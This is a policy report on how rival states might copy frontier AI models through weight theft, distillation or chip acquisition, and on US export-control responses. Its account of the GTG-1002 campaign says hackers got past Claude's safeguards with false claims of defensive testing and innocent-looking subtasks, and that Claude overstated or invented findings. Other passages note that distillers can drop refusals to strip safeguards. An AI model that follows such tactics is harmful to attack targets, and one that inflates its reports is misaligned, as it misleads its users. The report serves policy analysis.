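# Government concern about adversaries replicating frontier AI capabilities

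## How a frontier capability can be copied, and who in government acts on it

On 13 May 2026, 35 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the National Cyber Director about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier and kept from general release. They warned that adversaries such as China "will almost certainly try to obtain, copy, or steal comparable systems" (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The members repeated Anthropic's account that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched when the model was announced. An adversary with an equally good model could find many of the same flaws and exploit them before they were patched.

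The concern extends to frontier models in general, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, especially the US government, worry that a rival state will replicate such a model's capabilities by stealing it, training another model on its outputs or building one independently. They worry most about hacking capabilities, though the 35 members also mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear research, and AI research itself.

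How badly China wants American frontier models is less settled than "almost certainly" suggests. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described mixed incentives in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a commission that advises Congress. He pointed out that Beijing blocks American AI services at its firewall and promotes domestic chips even when that means shortages, and that Chinese companies compete mostly by giving away models that are good enough. But he thought the motive for theft was growing, because the best models had started to give a real advantage in hacking. Since outsiders could not try Mythos, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

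### Weights, interfaces and flaws

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Most users reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which the House Select Committee on China, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), defined as an interface for querying a model remotely without possessing the underlying system. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

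A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which only attackers knew about a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for such flaws, found it in time for a patch to go out before the attackers used it. The flaw was a zero-day while only the attackers knew about it, and any code they had written to use it would have been an exploit.

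Attackers would want the same skill Big Sleep has, which is what officials mean when they call a capability dual-use. Even a patch can help attackers, because they can work backwards from it to the flaw and attack anyone slow to install it. Lohn warned that AI makes this faster.

### Routes to replication

Stealing the weights gets an adversary the most for the least money. Reproducing a model takes data, algorithmic improvements and a great deal of computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (its structure, set before training) and the computing power to run it. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments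 of words). The thief then has the complete model, and nobody monitors how it is used.

Getting the file of model weights out is the hard part, and the file's large size makes copying easier to notice. Still, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

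A stolen model also becomes outdated as the frontier advances, so know-how may be worth more over time. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals those methods could save years. They are also harder to guard than weights, because they are in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer who had taken more than 1,000 files on the company's AI supercomputing infrastructure while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. According to the House Select Committee on China, it was the first American conviction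 for economic espionage involving AI. Files like these don't contain a working model, so the recipient still has to train one.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in. The adversary needs answers in bulk, which it usually gets through the API with false accounts and proxy services, and chips to train its own model. Sources disagree about how much of the original model's capability this reproduces. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign actors cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models this way (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes him as saying that they can release products that seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction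 of the cost, with the security protocols stripped out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the China committee in November, went further, writing that Chinese developers had harvested outputs to "replicate their capabilities". The difference matters for hacking because a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a distilled model can also write a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

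Distillation also fails if the adversary cannot query the model. Withholding Mythos from general release therefore blocked the easy way to copy it and, if Lohn is right, made stealing it more attractive.

Independent training asks the most of an adversary: engineers, data and a very large number of advanced chips. In return it gets a model that no foreign company can withdraw, plus the experience to build the next one. China has the engineers. Its weakness is chips, and the House Select Committee on China cited an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Chinese companies make up the shortfall from abroad in several ways:

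- They buy. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a previous-generation chip, case by case.
- They rent. Press reports that the committee collected had ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, using a cloud provider to deploy about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia, where Chinese engineers can use them remotely.
- They smuggle. In a case that US prosecutors brought in December 2025, over at least $160 million worth of chips, warehouse workers relabelled the goods with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN" and declared them as adapters.

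The committee concluded from this that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western supply and stolen capabilities. Its cases show that particular companies depend on foreign hardware, but not how far those companies would get without it, and Lohn called Chinese systems "impressively capable" regardless of how much of the progress came from theft. In practice, a laboratory can combine several routes. It can train on rented chips with some distilled data and a method that a new recruit brought, and an outsider would then struggle to say which of them made the difference.

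### Misuse without replication

Unlike these routes, misuse doesn't give the adversary a model or the means to make one. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used deceptive prompts to get the company's Claude model to do most of the work of an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The group used Anthropic's own service and never held the weights, and Anthropic detected the campaign. A developer can end misuse by closing the account, but that wouldn't stop an adversary who had stolen the weights.

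Some incidents come close to copying a capability. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. The 35 members of Congress correctly wrote that this was not theft of weights, but with the same access for long enough, the intruders could have collected outputs for distillation. Thieves could also target the flaws that a model has already found. Lohn noted that the companies hold backlogs of thousands of these flaws, which makes the companies more tempting targets. A thief who took such a list would gain zero-days but not the ability to find more.

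### Controls

| Route | What the adversary needs | What it ends up with | Control meant to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A way into the developer's systems; chips to run the model | The complete model, unmonitored | Weight security |
| Theft of know-how | An insider, a recruit or a break-in; chips and data | Faster progress on its own models | Splitting up sensitive knowledge, staff vetting, prosecution |
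| Distillation | Outputs in bulk, often through false accounts; chips to train on | A model with some of the original's abilities | Account checks, monitoring, fast revocation |
| Independent training | Engineers, data, and chips bought, rented or smuggled | Its own model and the means to build the next | Export rules for chips; proposed rules for rented computing power |
| Misuse (no replication) | An account, or someone else's access | Use of the model until the developer cuts it off | Limits on who may use the model |

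Private companies do much of this work. The chief executive of Irregular, a security company, co-wrote the RAND report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises an analysis of 38 ways to attack weights, sorted by the kind of attacker who could manage them, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and the five levels of protection set out in response. The levels are benchmarks that no company has to meet. Lohn found that the relevant state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, contain only generic requirements for incident reports and cyber defences, and he urged a more specific federal standard.

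The legal basis for account checks is even weaker. Distillation breaks the developers' terms of service, but Lohn could not say with confidence that it violates the laws on computer fraud, copyright circumvention or economic espionage. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would let the government name and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

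Chip rules, which the government sets itself, are the only control that affects every route to replication, because even someone who steals a model needs hardware to run it. They constrain training most, because it requires the most chips, and running a stolen model least, because that requires fewer. The rules also had a large gap in April 2026, when the House Select Committee on China described restrictions on renting controlled chips through the cloud as "non-existent".

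Nothing in the table applies to an open-weight model after its release. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, can't be relied on to stay in place either. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing them from one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Removing them from stolen weights would presumably cost a similar amount.

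### Agencies and legal instruments

Responsibility in Washington is spread over many offices, and the committees of Congress can investigate and propose laws but cannot issue a licence or patch a server. The bodies that recur in this history are these:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).
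- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, evaluates what AI models can do.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, has an AI Security Center that can exchange threat information with companies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and agencies find and repair weaknesses in their systems; Lohn described it as understaffed after layoffs.
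- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross at the time of the May letter, coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, advises the president and issued the April memorandum on distillation.
- The House Select Committee on China, under John Moolenaar, investigates how China acquires American technology.
- The House Homeland Security Committee, under Andrew Garbarino, oversees the department that contains CISA.
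- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, sometimes jointly with CAISI.

BIS has the strongest legal powers of the group. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or recipient. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, from this rule. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. Officials can add an organisation only if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (BIS, 2025). The Chinese AI developer Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025.

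BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and can send one without first publishing a rule. The letter is one of several notices that the law-firm summary *BIS issues best practices guidance for mitigating export diversion risk* (2024) describes, and it is stronger than a "red flag" letter, in which BIS asks the recipient to look into a suspicious customer before filling an order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

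## From encryption and chips to model weights, 1990s to May 2025

In the 1990s, long before it wrote to Anthropic, the US government tried to keep encryption software out of foreign hands. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had strong encryption largely to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret. Police and intelligence agencies feared they would no longer be able to read intercepted messages, and until 1996 the US government classed cryptographic tools as munitions.

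The export rules for encryption depended on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the time it takes to try every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break as a 40-bit one. According to Nunno's *Encryption Technology* (2001), a Congressional Research Service report, the State Department for many years allowed general exports only up to 40 bits. In January 1997, just after the government raised the limit to 56 bits, someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By the end of the decade, a digital-rights group had broken a 56-bit key in under a day with the help of nearly 100,000 personal computers.

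Americans could use any encryption within the United States. But most companies didn't want to build one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, so the export limit affected the domestic market too. The Clinton administration used that leverage to promote key escrow, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can request. The first version, the Clipper chip of 1993, was for telephones and left the keys with two government agencies. Industry and privacy groups opposed it, and it failed after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in its design in 1994. Later versions let private companies hold the keys and made it easier to export products that used escrow, but industry resisted those too.

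The availability of foreign encryption products gradually weakened the policy. A 1997 survey that Nunno cited found 656 such products from 29 countries. Two years later a university study found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them using strong encryption. Officials conceded that these products existed, but said that few people used them and that controls could still hold the technology back for a while. The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who had to register as an arms dealer before he could publish his encryption code online, persuaded a federal judge in 1996 that source code is speech. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled in another case that the First Amendment protects source code, according to *Previous Crypto Policy News* from EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case.

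By then the White House had given in, announcing in September 1999 that companies could export strong encryption to commercial users in most countries after what the Cato Institute's *Four Pillars Down* described as a one-time technical review. In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) present the opponents of the controls as having been right. They were writing for an advocacy group during a new fight over encryption, but it is hard to dispute their main evidence, that online banking, electronic medical records and much else were built on strong encryption. The controls also left a vulnerability that researchers discovered in 2015. Attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

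The encryption episode is a poor guide to chip controls but a fairly good one to open-weight models. Anyone with a textbook and an ordinary computer could write strong encryption software, but training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, and the model's weights stay secret unless the developer publishes them or they are leaked or stolen.

### Intrusion software

Governments next tried to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on lists of sensitive goods and control them under their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added a control related to "intrusion software", roughly meaning software designed to get past a computer's defences and then take data from it or make it run someone else's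 instructions. The control covered the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing that software, but not the software itself.

In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version of the controls that required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption that it would refuse licences for tools with zero-day capabilities. "Technology" in export law includes know-how, and security researchers objected that the same know-how goes into bug reports. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by sending the software's maker a working exploit. If the maker or any engineer receiving the exploit is foreign, sending it could count as an export, and the flaw would go unfixed while the researcher waited for a licence. Google said it might need thousands of licences, possibly tens of thousands. Firms that companies hire to test their networks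 by attacking them had the same problem.

BIS withdrew the proposal, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule includes a licence exception that covers most exports of these tools. The exception does not apply to certain governments, or to any exporter who has reason to know that the customer will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Because defenders and attackers use much the same tools, the rule depends mostly on who receives a tool and why.

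### Chips

Chips are easier to control than software because very few companies can make the best ones and they can't be copied electronically. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer aim to stay just a couple of generations ahead of China in advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The controls followed in October. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes four chokepoints that BIS chose because the United States and its allies had a large advantage in them: the chips, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines, and the software for designing both. The stated concern was China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance. Even when Chinese engineers have good ideas, chip controls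 can make testing them at scale slower and more expensive, because each training run takes longer, uses worse hardware or competes with other runs for the same machines.

The first version of the rules restricted a chip only if both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips exceeded set limits, so Nvidia made a model for China, the H800, with slower connections. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023, after a year of legal sales. Chinese companies also bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Gibson Dunn notes that they increasingly rented computing power in foreign data centres, which the rules didn't cover.

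### Weights

In 2023, the year one of Meta's models leaked, the US government began to treat model weights as something to protect. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, such as multiplications. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government who held the weights, how they were protecting them, and what happened when testers tried to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. The order didn't set a security standard for the weights. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

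How much protection would be enough was the question behind the RAND report of 2024. Its five security levels each correspond to a more capable kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
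| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

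RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The strongest protection is to disconnect the weights from the outside world, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep a copy connected to its customers. RAND called for more research on that problem, including work on hardware that would let a model answer queries without exposing its weights.

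RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty experts, who mostly agreed about the lower ones and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND had good reason to lean towards the pessimists, because national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would understate the danger.

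RAND did not say which level any existing model needed. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he worried less about current models than about those that would exist two years later.

Executive Order 14110 had also directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to advise on powerful open-weight models. In July 2024 the agency recommended against restricting them for the time being. It had considered how much danger open weights added beyond that posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence and be ready to act if circumstances changed, and did not claim that its judgement about the models of mid-2024 would hold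 for later ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the most ambitious of these controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" among the dangers of advanced models, alongside weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. Companies were to comply from 15 May.

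The rule first defined a new controlled item, classification 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same threshold as in the executive order. BIS chose computing power as a reasonable proxy for model performance. It exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption makes sense because there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is freely available. It also meant that every improvement in open models, including Chinese ones, would narrow the scope of the control.

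BIS then required a licence to export these weights, or advanced chips, anywhere in the world. Much of the rest of the rule consisted of exceptions, which depended on where the recipient was located and where it or its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Almost unrestricted |
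| 2 | Most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the EU | About 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027, with small orders exempt and more for vetted data centres | Allowed if a Tier 1 company sent them to a facility that met set security standards; otherwise BIS would normally refuse |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others | Refused, as before | Refused |

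A vetted Tier 2 company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS released this allowance quarterly and set it to keep the company's computing clusters about 12 months behind what BIS expected the most advanced models to need. A vetted Tier 1 company could put no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country, and an American one had to keep at least half in the United States. Governments that aligned their export controls with Washington's could double their country's cap.

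BIS also tried to stop the evasion it had seen since 2022. Companies that used the exceptions couldn't rent computing power to customers from Tier 3. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over closed weights above the threshold trained on controlled chips anywhere in the world, using a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to things made abroad with American technology. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on such technology, the rule would have covered nearly all closed models of that size. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted whether foreign developers would learn that the rule applied to them, let alone apply for licences.

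### DeepSeek

On 20 January, a week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, had cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

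The $5.6 million left out research, failed experiments and salaries, and many people quoted it as if it didn't. The amount of computing is more informative. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter (each weight that the model uses at a given step) and each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

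6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold BIS had just set. The Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, so it would not have stopped R1 anyway, but the result weakened the case for using computing power alone to identify which models mattered.

People drew opposite conclusions about the chip controls. DeepSeek had come close to the frontier using chips that Nvidia designed to get around the 2022 limits, which suggests that the first version of the controls was too loose. Yet Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, had said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The controls could have been too loose and still have hindered the company.

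Estimates of the American lead in AI fell, although the government had no official measurement of it. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, put the lead at two or three years. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, put it at three to six months. Neither man published a method, and Sacks was then arguing for more chip sales to friendly countries, which a narrow lead would make more urgent. R1's best-known results were in mathematics and programming rather than hacking.

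The House Select Committee on China offered a less favorable explanation of DeepSeek's speed in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It alleged that the company had very probably distilled American models and had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were under export restrictions. It also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and altering its answers to suit the Communist Party. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. This may well be true, but OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the public couldn't check its evidence. The chip allegation is also weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek could have bought many of the chips legally before the restrictions tightened. The committee called the distillation unlawful, but Lohn was later much less sure that it was.

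### Why BIS dropped the rule

Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule was losing support and had little time left. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, and the European Commission complained on the day the rule came out. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, publicly opposed it, but Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

The allies had a fair complaint, since the caps applied to countries whose only fault was not adopting American-style controls. But BIS had seen Chinese companies buy chips through subsidiaries in such countries, and controls that covered only China would not prevent this.

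On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, noted that these reasons closely matched the industry's criticism. The announcement contained no new assessment of the dangers that BIS had described in January. BIS also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models, and ways to keep chips from being diverted. It promised a replacement rule but left the formal rescission for later, so the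 old text stayed in the regulations (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*).

The controls, which would have been the first on exports of model weights according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, therefore never took practical effect. Even if they had, foreign customers could have kept using American models over the internet. The rule covered only the weights, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, holding that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were unchanged in June 2026, when the Commerce Department first required a licence for access to a model.

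## Espionage with Claude and the first distillation charges, September 2025 to April 2026

The Diffusion Rule was gone and the export rules did not cover remote access, so American AI companies decided for themselves which foreigners could use their models. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, but in mid-September 2025 it found that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main public account of the campaign.

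### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a few successful intrusions. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and passing information to the authorities.

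The hackers got past Claude's training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be doing defensive tests. Their software, built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, also split each operation into small technical jobs that looked innocent on their own. Several copies of Claude then surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they had taken. Most of the tools were open-source programs of the kind professional testers use, and the group's own software mainly connected them to the model.

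Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, inferring this from the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several a second. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of working time was therefore roughly 1 to 14 per cent, but it included approving major steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it and deciding which data to take. People also chose the targets, so Anthropic's phrase "largely executed without human intervention" can suggest less human control than there was.

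Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also harder to interpret because some of that work was worthless.

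Outsiders had little evidence with which to check Anthropic's account of who was responsible and how much the model contributed. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own systems. It also didn't explain why it attributed the group to the Chinese state. It may have had good reasons for withholding these details, because victims often want privacy and evidence of attribution can show intruders how they were caught. Publishing the report could both hurt and help Anthropic, since the report disclosed that the company's safeguards had failed for a while but also advertised the power of its model and the skill of its investigators.

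Anthropic could ban the group's accounts, but the group might not need Claude for its next operation. Anthropic thought other frontier models could probably be used the same way, although it could see only how its own were used. If hackers ran the same software on a good enough open-weight model, they would have no account for a company to ban.

### The House letters and hearing

On 26 November three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum XChange, a company that helps customers prepare for the threat of code-breaking by quantum computers, to testify. In its letter to Anthropic, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) concluded that the campaign showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercially available American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards and reacted quickly. The chairmen called AI agents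 a "force multiplier" that sped up intrusions and reduced the resources needed to sustain them. They also worried that hackers could use the same methods against the cloud companies that host AI systems.

The committee's letter presents no evidence of its own, and its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article from the same day. The accompanying press release, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), wrongly described an attack "against the U.S. company". The hackers had used Anthropic's product to attack other organisations.

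Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models, corrected this at the hearing on 17 December. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he testified that nobody had compromised Claude or infiltrated Anthropic, and that the group had spent heavily on network infrastructure to avoid detection. Graham presented the 80 to 90 per cent figure as an estimate too, but he applied it to work that had previously required people, which is a broader claim than the written report's figure for tactical work. His testimony put Anthropic's account under oath but did not independently confirm it, because it came from the same company and investigation.

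Much of the rest of the hearing was about policy. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. He also wanted to renew a 2015 law, due to expire the next month, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year. Josh Brecheen, one of the three chairmen, predicted that hackers would find other ways to get the technology whatever safeguards American companies adopted. According to Axios, Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for companies to share news of AI threats with the government and each other. Andy Ogles, who presided, said his subcommittee might set up a working group with industry.

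Such channels would help a company find and close the accounts behind an attack, but an adversary could still train its own model on answers it had already collected.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the "teacher" and the one that learns from them the "student". Language models write one token at a time, and before each one they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's probabilities until they resemble the teacher's. The standard method is to minimise

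L = −Σ T(v | c) · log S(v | c)

where c is the prompt plus the answer so far, v is a possible next token, and T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. The sum covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. L is at its lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives "parser" a probability of 60 per cent, "buffer" 30 and "header" 10. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student on all three numbers, so the student also learns that "buffer" was a reasonable choice. Someone buying answers through an API usually sees only the word the teacher produced. T is then 1 for that word and 0 for every other, and the formula becomes ordinary training on text. The student can still learn a lot this way, but it needs many more examples to learn how good the alternatives were.

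The companies also hide most of their models' reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and these notes, called chains of thought, are valuable training data because they show how to reach an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, describes chains of thought as a prime target for distillers. A distiller can ask the model to write out how it might have reached an answer, but the explanation may not match the hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining complete hidden reasoning or token probabilities from American models.

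A teacher model can score a student model's answers as well as supply answers to copy. The student then learns to write answers that score well. Because it isn't copying the teacher's text, it can find solutions that the teacher would not have written. The teacher can also generate practice tasks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation can contribute at several points in training, including pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text.

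Research suggests that distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models were about as good as ChatGPT, but closer testing showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's style rather than its knowledge. Reasoning seems to transfer better. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these beat a model of the same size that had learned mathematics and programming by trial and error.

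Neither result is about hacking. Writing an exploit for an unknown flaw usually takes many attempts, each informed by the results of the last. A student model would probably learn more from records of a model using tools and recovering from its mistakes than from finished code. The student also need not inherit the teacher's safeguards, because the distiller can leave refusals out of the training data.

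### The charges of early 2026

DeepSeek had already been accused of distillation in January 2025, when David Sacks claimed "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that the attempts were continuing. In its letter, quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), it mentioned "new, obfuscated methods" and said that DeepSeek was also targeting other American laboratories. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

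Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude. It also gave figures for each company.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
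|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

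MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total. Moonshot, which faced a separate charge later in 2026 over its Kimi K3 model, started with general requests and then tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude explain the reasoning behind finished answers step by step and grade answers against set criteria. Both tasks produce training data.

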